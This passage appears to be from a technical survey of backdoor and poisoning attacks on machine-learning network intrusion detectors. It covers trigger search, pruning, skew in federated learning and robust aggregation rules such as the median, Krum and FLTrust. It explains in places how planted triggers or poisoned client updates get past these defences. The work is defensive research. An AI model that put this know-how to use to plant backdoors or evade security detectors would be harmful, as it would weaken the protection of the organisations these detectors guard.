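The search is not enough by itself to identify a backdoor. In the example described earlier, the poisoned feature ranked 21st and needed a change of 4.0 in rescaled units, while four unpoisoned timing features needed only 0.48 to 0.93. Any useful feature helps separate attacks from benign traffic, so moving it towards benign values can fool a clean model too. A trigger may be an unusual value that takes a much larger change to reach, so ranking features by the smallest change can put ordinary weaknesses first.

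Neural Cleanse, a similar search for image classifiers, looks for a class that is suspiciously easy to reach compared with the others. Severi and colleagues explain that this method does not carry over to a detector with only two classes, benign and malicious.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without some assumption about the training data. If every training flow with a certain value is labelled benign, the value predicts that label, and a model can learn to use it whether or not an attacker put it there.

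Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, ran into this problem on network data. They plotted how a detector's average prediction changed with each feature, and their planted backdoor appeared as a sharp dip towards "benign". But the detectors also depended strongly on another packet-header value, only because it happened to differ between attack and benign traffic in the two laboratory datasets. An analyst would be right to distrust both patterns, but only the backdoor came from poisoning.

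Spelter and colleagues get the missing information from a small set of trusted data. They use this data to train a reference model with the same design as the suspect model, so that the reference reproduces the suspect's normal behaviour. They then run the same search on both. A weakness that comes from the traffic itself should appear in both models, while a backdoor should appear only in the suspect one.

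They compare the models on two measures for each feature: the size of the smallest successful change and the highest ASR. They divide each difference by the largest one found for any feature, which gives two numbers, D for the change and A for the ASR, between 0 and 1. The feature's score is

score = (D + A + √(D² + A²)) / 3

When the team poisoned flow duration, its smallest change differed by 5.80 between the models, more than for any other feature, so D = 1. Its highest attack success rate (ASR) differed by 0.1625, and the largest such difference for any feature was 0.185, so A = 0.1625/0.185 = 0.88. Flow duration scored 1.07, and the next-highest feature scored 0.67.

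The ranking was less clear in another test, where the team poisoned the total time between the server's packets. This feature scored 0.889, second to the server's packet rate at 0.914, which contradicts the paper's statement that the poisoned feature always scored significantly higher than the rest. Both features depend on how quickly the server sends its packets, and the third feature scored only 0.667. An analyst who checked the top few features would probably find the trigger, but acting only on the top feature would mean treating the wrong one.

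The score also cannot show whether a model has a backdoor. The formula divides by the largest difference, so even for a clean model some feature always has D = 1 and a score of at least 0.67, unless the smallest changes are the same in both models. Spelter and colleagues report rankings only for poisoned models. To detect backdoors with this method, an operator would first need to run it on several clean models to see how large the differences are by chance.

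The differences in attack success rate (ASR) are also small. If the highest ASR for flow duration was close to 1 in the poisoned model, it was more than 0.8 in the reference model. A large enough change in duration would then get most attacks past either model, and the poison would mainly affect how large that change had to be.

### Removing the backdoor

An operator who knows the trigger and still has the training data can delete or correct the records that contain it and train a new model. Without the data, the operator can prune the network by disabling some of its neurons. Spelter and colleagues compare each neuron's activity on triggered and clean flows. They set the weights of the neurons most related to the trigger to zero until the attack success rate falls below a set limit, then briefly train the network on new clean flows.

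Pruning reduced the ASR for password guessing to between 0.01 and 0.03 at four of the five poisoning rates. The exception was 0.005%, the lowest rate that gave a perfect ASR before pruning, where the ASR was still 0.26, close to the unpruned model's 0.28 at 0.001% poisoning. The paper does not explain this exception and reports no repeated runs for these figures, so it could be due to chance in a single training run. An operator would need to test the pruned model with the trigger before relying on it.

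The trigger alone probably has little effect, because most of the pruned models labelled only 1 to 3% of the triggered attacks benign. Most of the 0.28 ASR at the lowest poisoning rate therefore probably comes from poisoning, although the table has no result for an unpoisoned model to confirm this.

Bachl and colleagues had much less success with pruning. Their neural network was 99.8% accurate on CIC-IDS2017, and the trigger worked essentially every time. Pruning did not remove the backdoor at all. Most neurons responded to both ordinary and triggered traffic, so there was no separate group to disable. Further training on clean data took more effort than training a new model.

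Bachl and colleagues disabled the neurons that were least active on clean data, which does not require knowing the trigger. Spelter and colleagues instead chose the neurons that responded to a trigger they had already identified, so successful pruning may depend on identifying the trigger correctly.

Bachl and colleagues had more success removing the backdoor from random forests. They removed tree endpoints that clean validation data rarely or never reached, starting with the least used. On UNSW-NB15, this almost eliminated the backdoor, and accuracy was still above 99% after they had removed 90% of the endpoints. On CIC-IDS2017, the trigger still worked about 30% of the time, because some ordinary flows contained the same pattern.

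*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find and remove backdoors without trusted data. The researchers poisoned 1% of a dataset of about 1.9 million flows from a simulated small business, relabelling the triggered attacks as benign. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to each "benign" decision and grouped flows with similar contributions. The triggered flows formed a separate group, dominated by the poisoned features. The researchers removed the backdoor by deleting the neural network's connections that led from those features and were typical of that group.

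| Attacks caught | No trigger | With trigger | With trigger, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in one feature | 91.3% | 5.2% | 90.9% |
| Trigger in two features | 90.9% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Overall accuracy was still about 98% when every test flow contained the trigger, because attacks made up so little of the data. So a backdoor can go unnoticed even when the test data include the trigger, if accuracy is the only measure reported.

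This method works only if the operator has data that contains the trigger. It also cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting, so someone who knows the network has to judge whether a suspicious feature makes sense.

### Other models, trusted data and adaptive attackers

Spelter and colleagues tested their method on one dataset and one type of model, but they expect it to work more widely. The trigger search needs only a model's predictions, so an operator could also run it on a random forest or XGBoost, but those models have no neurons to prune. Models other than neural networks can also be backdoored. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Pleiter and colleagues had earlier planted strong backdoors in both XGBoost and transformer-based classifiers, including with a clean-label version of the attack.

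The paper's description suggests that the 80/20 split did not keep each attack campaign entirely in the training set or the test set. If so, this is another limit, because the attack success rate might be different for a new tool or target. Høyheim and Bachl and their colleagues restricted their triggers to packet-header fields that an attacker can set in real traffic, so their backdoors are more realistic than ones made by editing features directly.

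The trusted data may be the hardest requirement to meet. Severi and colleagues note that experts have to check security data by hand, which costs far more than checking photographs. They tested Selective Amnesia, an existing defence that makes a network forget what it has learned and then retrains it on trusted data. A trusted set equal to 1% of the training data was too small to stop their attack. With 5%, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from about 0.65 to 0.30, and even 10% did not block the attack completely. Spelter and colleagues say only that their trusted set is small, and do not test how its size affects the ranking.

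This requirement might be easier to meet when the poisoning rate is low. If an attacker has poisoned 650 of 13 million flows, a random 1% sample would contain only about six or seven of them. That may be too few to plant the backdoor in the reference model, even if nobody checks the sample. Random sampling would not work against an attacker who poisoned 1% of the data, and the sample would still contain accidental label errors.

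The experiments also don't test attackers who know about the defence, a gap Abad and colleagues found in almost all the papers they reviewed. Spelter and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger spread over several features may produce a weaker signal in each, but they report rankings only for single-feature triggers. When Høyheim and colleagues used two features instead of one, each feature's contribution fell, but their method still found the trigger. Severi and colleagues expect that an attacker could avoid their grouping method by including unimportant features in the trigger, though this would probably lower the ASR. They did not measure by how much.

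## Rare attack classes and uneven sites when nobody is attacking

A detector can miss an attack because its training data contains too few examples of it. In federated learning, the sites also see different traffic, and averaging their models can undo part of what each has learned. In one experiment on Edge-IIoTset, with no attacker involved, a neural network trained across very uneven sites scored 30 points of F1 below a centrally trained one. In another, stronger skew between sites lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

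### Four kinds of skew

Suppose a hospital, a factory and a university train a detector together. Their data can be uneven in four ways:

| Skew | Example | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Rare classes | the three sites together have 87 SQL injection flows among millions | errors on these flows barely change the average loss |
| Different attacks | only the university sees password guessing | training at the other two sites works against that class |
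| Different benign traffic | the factory's sensors send tiny readings, the hospital sends large scans | a packet size that is normal at one site is suspicious at another |
| Different amounts of data | the hospital has 40 times as many flows as the factory | the hospital dominates the average |

Rare classes are a problem even for a single organisation. The other three problems exist only between sites, and researchers call data that differs in these ways non-IID. Bouzinis, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues (2025) point out in *StatAvg* that intrusion detection research has mostly dealt with differences in labels and amounts of data and neglected differences in features.

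*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) ranks the factors that slow federated training. It rates uneven labels as a medium influence, below variety within each class and the use of many unreliable devices as clients instead of a few organisations. The number of records matters little. The evidence comes from images, text and graphs, so the ranking may not hold for network traffic.

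### What class weights and resampling change

Training normally minimises the average loss over all records. If class c has n_c of the N records and an average loss of L_c, the total is

L = Σ_c (n_c / N) L_c

SQL injection makes up 87 of the 16,232,943 flows in the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 tables, so its weight in the average loss is about 0.000005. If SQL injection and benign flows started with the same average loss, doubling the loss on every SQL injection flow would change the total about as much as raising the loss on benign flows by 0.0006%.

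Rarity makes an attack class harder to detect mainly when its traffic resembles traffic from other classes. For example, a dataset might contain a million benign flows and 100 web attacks, with all 100 attacks having the same features as 400 of the benign flows. A well-trained model gives each of these 500 flows an attack score of 100/500 = 0.2. Because this is below a threshold of 0.5, the model misses every attack.

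There are three common remedies. Class weights multiply the loss on each attack by some number w, undersampling discards benign flows, and oversampling copies attacks or creates similar ones. In this example, a weight of 10, keeping one benign flow in ten and copying each attack ten times all have the same effect. They turn a score p into

p_new = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 10, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.71. The detector now catches all 100 attacks but also flags the 400 benign flows, so 80% of these alarms are false. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would have done the same. None of the remedies adds information that could separate the two groups. With w = 10,000, which makes both classes count equally here, the detector would raise an alarm wherever more than about one flow in 10,000 is an attack.

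The remedies have different side effects. Undersampling may discard the only examples of some unusual but harmless traffic. Copying rare attack records makes a model more likely to memorise those few attacks, and interpolated records may fall among benign ones. In a federation, a site with no SQL injection records has none to reweight or copy.

A detector can miss a rare attack even when all classes in its training data are the same size. Bouzinis and colleagues divided CICIoT2023 among five clients, set aside each client's test data, and then oversampled its training data, an order that avoids the leakage described earlier. Each training set grew from 64,050 to 373,176 records, which is exactly eight times 46,647, so they apparently raised all eight classes to that size. Their best method still recognised only 31% of the password-guessing records. They did not test it without oversampling,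 so the gain from the extra records is unknown.

The same model had an accuracy of 97.64%, but its confusion matrix shows that it labelled about 14% of benign flows as attacks. The paper reports a false positive rate of 0.33%, which is an average of the rates calculated by treating each class in turn as positive and the rest as negative. That average is a poor indicator of how many false alarms an operator would get.

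### Why an average can be worse than every local model

Every site starts each federated round with the same model. Each site then trains its copy on its own traffic, so the copies diverge, which researchers call client drift.

Consider a site that never sees floods. A multiclass neural network has an offset b for each class, which raises or lowers that class's score on every flow. A training step changes the flood offset in proportion to

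(share of floods in the site's data) − (average probability the model gives to floods)

The first term is zero at this site, so every step lowers the offset. If nine equally large sites lower it by 1 and the only site with floods raises it by 1, the averaged offset falls by 0.8. The combined model becomes less likely to classify any traffic as a flood, even though one site had good examples.

Bilal, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026) saw a related effect in *Dataset-Centric Evaluation of Federated Intrusion Detection Models in IoT Networks*. One client had many floods and more data than the others, while another had more scanning. In early rounds, the first client dominated the average and the combined model detected scans poorly.

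Averaging can also fail when every site has found a good model. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies a feature x by u and then by v. One site learns u = 2 and v = 3, and another learns u = −2 and v = −3, so both compute 6x. Averaging their weights gives u = 0 and v = 0, and the resulting model gives every flow the same score. Complete cancellation is unlikely when each round starts from shared weights, but long local training on very different data makes partial cancellation more likely.

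*FD-IDS* (Peng, Wu and Xiao, 2025) divided Edge-IIoTset among nine simulated clients with mild skew. After the first training round, the clients' own models had accuracies from 88.75% to 91.94%, but the model made by averaging all nine reached only 85.27%. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of botnet traffic, the averaged model was also less accurate than the worst client's after one round, at 53.21% against 55.10%. After 40 rounds on Edge-IIoTset, however, the averaged model reached 94.82%, slightly better than any client's own.

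### Simulated sites and real organisations

Public datasets rarely come from several organisations, so researchers have to invent the sites. The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of shares that add up to 1. For K sites, the probability density of the shares p_1, …, p_K is proportional to

p_1^(α−1) × p_2^(α−1) × … × p_K^(α−1)

The shares tend to be nearly equal when the concentration α is large, while one or two sites tend to get almost everything when it is well below 1. Each share averages 1/K, with a standard deviation of √((K − 1) / (K²(Kα + 1))). With five sites, the standard deviation is 5.6 percentage points for α = 10 and 32.7 points for α = 0.1.

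The researcher draws one list for every class and distributes its records accordingly. Here are typical results for an invented dataset of 10,000 benign flows, 1,000 password guesses and 1,000 floods:

| Site | Benign, α = 10 | Guesses, α = 10 | Floods, α = 10 | Benign, α = 0.1 | Guesses, α = 0.1 | Floods, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 260 | 200 | 300 | 0 | 610 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 180 | 130 | 0 | 970 | 0 |
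| 3 | 2,100 | 150 | 250 | 8,800 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 220 | 190 | 900 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 190 | 230 | 0 | 20 | 390 |

At α = 10, any of the five sites could train a reasonable detector alone. At α = 0.1, sites 2 and 5 have no benign traffic. Site 3 has no attack records but holds 73% of all records, so it gets 73% of the weight in the average. A single draw therefore changes both the mix of attacks and the amount of data, which makes the two effects hard to separate in an experiment.

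The same α can also represent different amounts of skew. García-Sáez, Ruiz-Villafranca and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid clustering-guided federated learning for robust intrusion detection*, divide each class among the sites, as in the table, while Peng and colleagues draw a mix of classes for each site, so an α of 0.1 in one study is not equivalent to 0.1 in the other.

Real organisations probably look like neither column. Every working network has benign traffic, usually far more of it than attacks, so a site with nothing but password guessing is implausible. A Dirichlet partition also gives every site benign traffic from the same laboratory, whereas a hospital and a factory run different devices and programs, and that difference may matter most. The partition also scatters each attack campaign over several sites at random, so those sites hold near-copies of the same flows.

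The method's advantage is that a researcher can repeat an experiment with increasing skew while keeping everything else the same. An α of 0.1 is useful as a stress test, but it is a poor estimate of what a group of companies would experience.

Some studies divide the data more naturally. Bilal and colleagues gave each of six Edge-IIoTset clients the traffic of particular devices or applications. According to Peng and colleagues, Belarbi and colleagues split another dataset by the address of the targeted machine. Both methods preserve differences in benign traffic between clients, though each dataset's traffic still comes from a single testbed.

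Natural divisions in the data can also make training harder. Nguyen and colleagues compare two versions of a handwriting collection. Median accuracy was 80.9% in studies that grouped the images by writer and 88.8% in studies of the other version. The studies used different models and training lengths, so the grouping may account for only part of the gap.

### How much uneven sites cost on Edge-IIoTset

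The largest reported losses come from García-Sáez and colleagues. They used 201,393 Edge-IIoTset records in 15 classes and divided them among 10 or 15 clients. Each client kept a random 20% of its records for testing. Training lasted ten rounds, with three passes over the local data per round, and the centrally trained comparison models made 30 passes. The table gives F1 weighted by class size:

| Model | Central training | Plain averaging, α = 0.3 | Plain averaging, α = 0.1 | Grouped clients, α = 0.3 | Grouped clients, α = 0.1 |
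|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 91.8% | 86.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| Support vector machine | 91.6% | 90.2% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 91.3% |
| Neural network | 93.0% | 70.6% | 62.7% | 91.5% | 82.4% |
| Convolutional network | 94.1% | 84.5% | 73.0% | 93.5% | 87.8% |

(A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small filters along its whole input. "Grouped clients" is the team's own method, explained below.)

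With plain averaging and α = 0.1, the models scored 4 to 30 points lower than with central training. The two neural networks had the largest drops, which is consistent with the argument about cancelling weights.

These final scores depend heavily on when training stopped. At α = 0.1, the convolutional network with plain averaging scored 88.0% after round 5, 96.1% after round 8 and 73.0% after round 10. Stopping after round 8 would have put plain averaging ahead of both grouping (91.0%) and central training. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much of the 21-point drop in the table comes from skew and how much from chance variation in the last round.

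Peng and colleagues trained for 40 rounds and found much smaller losses. They report accuracy for three versions of their detector, with a penalty and distillation as the two remedies:

| Remedy | α = 1 | α = 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 94.74% | 91.89% | 2.85 points |
| Distillation only | 94.73% | 92.99% | 1.74 points |
| Both | 94.82% | 93.86% | 0.96 points |

The baseline is mild skew instead of central training, which makes the losses look smaller. Training length probably matters more than the choice of baseline. At α = 0.1, the full method's accuracy was 77.12% after one round, nearly 17 points below its final score. Uneven data slows training, so in a short experiment, unfinished training can look like permanent damage.

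More training rounds do not always make up for uneven data. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of clothing images in which a model reached 80% accuracy after 3,500 rounds on evenly divided data, but only 70% after 15,000 rounds on uneven data.

Earlier Edge-IIoTset results that Peng and colleagues quote also show small drops in accuracy. Ferrag and colleagues' neural network fell from 93.89% when data was spread evenly across clients to 91.74% when it was spread unevenly, and two networks tested by Rashid and colleagues each lost about half a percentage point.

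Bilal and colleagues got high scores on six broad classes with their device-based split. After 50 rounds of plain averaging, macro-F1 was 93% for an LSTM (a network designed for sequences) and 95% for a transformer (the type of network behind language models). They conclude that federated training performs nearly as well as central training, but their results tables include no centrally trained model, so it is unknown how much skew lowered the scores. Their test data also had roughly equal numbers of benign and attack records.

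### A penalty for moving away from the global model

The simplest remedy for drift is FedProx, which adds a penalty to each client's loss:

local loss + (μ/2) ‖w − w_global‖²

The penalty grows as a client's weights w move further from the global ones. This slows forgetting, but a site cannot learn from it about an attack absent from its data. A large penalty strength μ also prevents useful learning. The values of μ vary widely, from 0.001 for Bilal and colleagues to 0.1 for García-Sáez and colleagues. Peng and colleagues set μ to 0.01 but multiply the whole penalty by another 0.1, so it is as weak as Bilal's.

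The benefit is inconsistent. In García-Sáez and colleagues' experiment at α = 0.1, the penalty raised F1 by 6 points for logistic regression and 11 for the convolutional network, but lowered it by 4 for the support vector machine and 2 for the other neural network. Bilal and colleagues found gains of about 1 point on Edge-IIoTset.

They also tested FedNova, which divides each client's update by its number of training steps so that a busy site does not dominate just because it trained for longer. Macro-F1 was about 1.5 points higher than with plain averaging, but they acknowledge that differences of this size might not be statistically significant.

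### Learning from the global model's probabilities

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's probabilities. *FD-IDS* uses it in every round to train each client's model to imitate the global model. Half of the main loss comes from the true labels and half from the difference between the two models' probabilities. If a client has no floods in its data, the global model can still give some of its flows a small probability of being floods, and learning from those probabilities keeps the client's model from losing its ability to recognize floods.

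A setting called temperature makes such small hints more visible. If the global model gives three classes raw scores of 6, 3 and 0, the usual conversion into probabilities yields 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. Peng and colleagues first divide the scores by a temperature of 3, which gives 67%, 24% and 9%.

Adding distillation to the penalty improved accuracy by 2 points at α = 0.1 and by less than 0.1 points at α = 1. The true gain may be smaller, because the team seems to have used accuracy on the test data to choose the temperature and the balance between the two losses.

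The Edge-IIoTset scores have another weakness. The team converted text categories into yes-or-no features, then kept the 25 features that shared the most information with the label. If the two spellings of zero that Galal found were still in the file, this selection would have favoured the features made from them. Normal traffic would then be easy to recognise at every site, however unevenly the attacks were spread.

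*FD-IDS* also reports a "false negative rate", which fell from 8.11% to 6.14% with distillation. Every reported value equals 100% minus accuracy, so it is the overall error rate rather than the share of attacks missed.

### Separate models for similar sites

García-Sáez and colleagues train separate models for groups of similar clients. Each client sorts its records into a few clusters and sends the server each cluster's size, centre and spread. From the second round on, it sorts them according to its own model's predictions. The server groups clients with similar clusters into "families" and averages models only within a family. Clients that don't fit any family get a global model. The cluster summaries add only about 1% to what each client uploads.

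The abstract gives an F1 up to 19.9% higher than standard methods, but the introduction gives up to 12%. Neither figure matches the largest gap in the results, which is 55 points for a neural network on the X-IIoTID dataset. On Edge-IIoTset at α = 0.1, grouping beat plain averaging by 3 to 20 points.

Part of this advantage may come from the test. Each client's model is tested only on that client's own mix of classes, which can make the task very easy. In the invented example with α = 0.1, a program that always gave each site's most common label would be right 97% of the time. A family model can also lose the ability to detect every attack its members have never seen without its score falling, even though learning about such attacks is one of the main reasons to join a federation. Peng and colleagues appear to have used a shared test set, since one of their clients scored only 7.32% after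 the first round at α = 0.1.

The families were also unstable. With 15 clients and α = 0.1, the server formed five or six families, and a client stayed in the same family for only 2.2 to 2.6 rounds on average.

### Shared feature statistics

*StatAvg* deals with differences in features between clients. Clients usually rescale each feature using their own mean and standard deviation, so the same scaled value can represent different raw values. If packets average 200 bytes at one site and 1,000 at another, both with a standard deviation of 100, a 400-byte packet at the first site and a 1,200-byte packet at the second both become 2.

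Bouzinis and colleagues have each client i send its mean μ_i and variance σ_i² to the server before training starts. If client i holds a share s_i of all records, the server computes

μ = Σ s_i μ_i and σ² = Σ s_i (σ_i² + (μ_i − μ)²)

These are exactly the mean and variance of the pooled data. In the packet example, with two sites of equal size, μ is 600 and σ is 412, so the two packets become −0.49 and 1.46 and the model can tell them apart.

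With five clients on CICIoT2023, accuracy rose from 89.71% with plain averaging to 97.64%, and average recall across classes rose from 70.2% to 76.0%. On records of memory use from ordinary computers, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 83.9%.

These gains are surprising because the clients had equal amounts of data and the same mix of labels, drawn at random from one collection. But one memory feature had a variance of 3.5 million at one client and 180 million at another, perhaps because of a few extreme values, so local rescaling shrank the same value about seven times more at the second. Some of the apparent damage from uneven sites may therefore come from a preprocessing fault that is easy to fix.

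### The loss to subtract before blaming an attacker

In tests on Edge-IIoTset, skew lowered scores by anywhere from about half a point of accuracy to 30 points of F1. The largest drop came with plain averaging, α = 0.1 and only ten rounds. For longer training with a remedy for skew, 1 to 3 points is a better estimate. An experiment that compares a poisoned federation at α = 0.1 with a centrally trained detector could therefore report a 20-point drop that the attacker didn't cause. The right comparison is an unpoisoned federation with the same partition and number of rounds, run several times, because the score of a single clean run can change by 23 points in two rounds.

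The harm to detection of individual attack types is much less certain. García-Sáez and colleagues and Peng and colleagues report only overall scores. Bilal and colleagues show confusion matrices, but only for broad groups of attacks, and in these injection attacks are often mistaken for information gathering. None of them test on held-out campaigns, so near-copies of test records in the training data may hide some of the damage.

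Interception, fingerprinting and ransomware together make up about 0.6% of the Edge-IIoTset records that García-Sáez and colleagues used, so even the smallest loss in the *FD-IDS* table, 0.96 points, could include a complete failure to recognise all three. The 10 or 15 clients shared only about 40 interception records, so most would have had no more than one in their test data. If an attacker tried to make such a detector ignore interception, nobody could tell from these scores whether it had detected any before the attack.

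## Poisoned clients in federated detectors with uneven data

A federated server combines models from sites without seeing their data, so a malicious site can send it a poisoned model. Many defences look for sites whose updates differ from the rest. But an honest site also sends an unusual update if it is the only one to see a particular attack, and the defence may discard that update. In one experiment with no attacker, three standard defences lowered accuracy from 98% to between 74% and 78%.

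*Federated Learning and Network Security* (Busnel and Lavaur, 2025) names both differences in clients' data and the identification of malicious contributions as notable challenges for federated detectors. These challenges are hard to separate, as a small example shows.

### An honest outlier among five clients

Suppose a hospital, a factory, an office, a warehouse and a university train a detector together. All five see floods, but only the university sees password guessing. Each site sends the server its changes to the detector's weights, and the table shows the changes to two of these weights. The flood weight raises the attack score for floods, and the login weight raises it for repeated failed logins.

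| Client | Change to flood weight | Change to login weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Factory | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Office | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Warehouse | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| University | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| **Plain average** | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| **Median** | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The coordinate-wise median is one of the simplest forms of robust aggregation. For each weight, the server sorts the clients' changes and takes the middle one. The sorted changes to the login weight are −0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01 and 0.90, so the median is 0.00. The model still learns about floods but learns nothing from the university. Plain averaging would have kept a fifth of the university's change.

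If a malicious client replaces the university, relabels password guessing as benign and sends −0.90, the average falls to −0.18. The median is −0.01, so the attack fails if the server uses the median. The median filters out both the attacker's update and the university's because each is far from those of the other four clients. The server cannot tell from the updates which of the two is honest.

### Trimmed mean, Krum and trust scores

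The trimmed mean removes the β largest and β smallest changes to each weight and averages the rest. With β = 1, the server averages −0.01, 0.00 and 0.01 for the login weight, and the university again has no effect.

Krum chooses one client's whole update. The operator must first set f, the assumed number of malicious clients. For each of the n clients, the server adds up the squared distances from that client's update to the n − f − 2 closest other updates, then adopts the update with the lowest total. With f = 1 in the example, the hospital has the lowest total, 0.0018, and the university has 1.60. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

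A server with its own trusted data can compare clients with that data instead of with each other. In FLTrust, the best-known method of this kind, the server trains its own update g₀ and gives a client with update g the trust score

trust = max(0, g·g₀ / (‖g‖ ‖g₀‖))

A client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's own update, g₀, with negative values set to zero. The server rescales every client update to the length of g₀ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights.

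If the trusted data contains floods but no password guessing, and g₀ is (0.30, 0.00), the university and the attacker who sends −0.90 both get a trust score of 0.29. If the data also contains password guessing, g₀ might be (0.30, 0.40), which raises the university's score to 0.94 and lowers the attacker's to zero. The server can therefore use trust scores to distinguish an honest outlier from an attacker, but only for attacks it already has examples of.

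| Rule | Malicious clients tolerated | Out of 20 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | none | 0 |
| Median | fewer than half | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | as many as the rule removes from each end | 6, if it removes 30% from each end |
| Krum | f, provided that n > 2f + 2 | 8 |
| Trust scores | no fixed limit | depends on the trusted data |

For rules that compare clients with each other, these limits give little protection unless honest updates are similar. If five honest clients change a weight by 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, two attackers who both send −1 move the median only from 0.10 to 0.09. If the honest changes are −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the same two attackers move it from 0.1 to −0.2. Uneven data makes honest updates differ more, so attackers can shift the result further even when the number of malicious clients is within the limit. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues,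 2026) cites work by Fang and colleagues in which optimised attacks got past both Krum and the median under certain conditions.

### Robust rules with no attacker present

Thein, Shiraishi and Morii (2024), in *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection system*, measured what robust rules cost when every client is honest. They took 170,000 records from N-BaIoT, the botnet dataset, and trained a binary detector across 20 clients. They divided the data evenly, by a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1, or so that half of the clients had only benign traffic. In the attacked runs below, six clients relabelled their attack records as benign. The table gives accuracy:

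| Data and attack | Plain averaging | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, no attacker | 99.0% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Even, six malicious clients | 93.3% | 85.2% | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| α = 0.1, no attacker | 99.1% | 97.9% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| α = 0.1, six malicious clients | 92.8% | 52.9% | 94.4% | 74.8% |
| Half without attacks, no attacker | 97.9% | 74.5% | 78.1% | 77.8% |
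| Half without attacks, six malicious clients | 76.1% | 52.9% | 52.9% | 63.7% |

The models in these runs had an F1 of zero and an accuracy of 52.9%, which is the share of benign records in the data. They therefore labelled every record benign.

The fifth row is the clearest case of the honest-outlier problem. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that the median model missed about 54% of attacks and the other two robust models about 46 to 47%, while plain averaging missed about 3%. Half of the clients had only ever seen benign traffic, and the robust rules seem to have treated what the other clients had learned about attacks as extreme values. FL-Defender, which checks the last layer of each client's network for signs of poisoning, produced a model that detected no attacks.

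At α = 0.1, the same rules lost at most about one point without an attacker. Strong skew therefore does not always cause these rules to fail, and the damage may depend more on how many clients lack a whole class.

Poisoning sometimes improved accuracy. When half of the clients had no attacks in their data and six malicious clients relabelled benign traffic as attacks, the trimmed mean's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 96.6%, probably because the poison offset the model's bias towards "benign". Reporting only the poisoned run would have made the trimmed mean look like an excellent defence.

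The comparison is slightly unfair to multi-Krum, because Thein and colleagues set it to expect five malicious clients when there were six.

### How much label flipping harms a federation

In *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) systematically studied label flipping in federated intrusion detectors. They found that its effects ranged from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the training settings and the dataset, and concluded that countering the attack is not trivial when clients' data differ.

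The way the targeted class is split among clients may explain part of this range. Suppose one of ten clients relabels all its password-guessing traffic as benign. If the ten clients have equal shares of that class, 10% of its labels are wrong, which most models would tolerate. But a Dirichlet partition with a small α can give the malicious client 90% of the class, and then 90% of the labels are wrong. A paper would describe both experiments as having one malicious client in ten, the share that Nowroozi and colleagues used.

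An earlier result on Edge-IIoTset fits this explanation. In *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs* (2023), Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues report that poisoning lowered accuracy at classifying attacks from 94.93% to 85.98% with evenly spread data, and from 94.18% to 30.04% with uneven data. Uneven data therefore lowered accuracy by 56 points under poisoning, compared with less than one point without it.

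Limiting the size of each client's update offers little protection, because label flipping can produce updates of normal size. The defence in *AntiFLipper* (2025) compares the accuracy each client reports with the accuracy expected from its mix of labels. In a test on moderately skewed image data, 40% of clients flipped all their labels. The defence identified all of them and flagged no honest clients, and mean accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 69.2% for the best alternative. The paper acknowledges that a low score is ambiguous. Detection was limited when malicious clients falsified their reports and the skew was severe.

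### Why joined forests withstood a malicious client

Muallem and colleagues tested a federation in which the server averages nothing. Each of three clients trained a random forest of 100 trees on part of CIC-IDS2017, and the server joined them into one forest of 300 trees that vote on every flow. One client reversed the labels of a random share of its training flows:

| Labels reversed | Malicious client's own accuracy | Joined forest's accuracy |
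|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The joined forest held steady because a wrong answer needs at least 151 of the 300 votes. Even if all 100 poisoned trees are wrong about a flow, at least 51 of the 200 unpoisoned trees must make the same mistake. Averaging a neural network's weights lacks this safeguard because each of three equal clients contributes a third of every weight. Muallem and colleagues expect poisoning to measurably damage ordinary averaging and plan to test this.

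A majority vote can also override an honest client whose data differs from the others'. If only one client had seen web attacks, 200 trees that had learned nothing about them could outvote its 100. The experiment largely avoided this situation because the team sent 60% of each attack type to one client and shared out the other 40%.

Muallem and colleagues propose that the server test each client's model on shared data and flag any client whose accuracy falls well below the others'. In their experiment, this would have exposed the malicious client once it reversed 40% of its labels. But an honest client with no examples of a common attack in its training data would also score badly, and a malicious client that relabelled only a rare attack would lose little accuracy.

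The figure of 84.33% is puzzling. Reversing 60% of the labels in both classes makes the wrong label more common in each, so the malicious client's forest should misclassify most flows. Its poisoning may have been weaker than the paper describes. The results also come from a single run, so the small differences between the joined forests are uncertain.

### WeiDetect step by step

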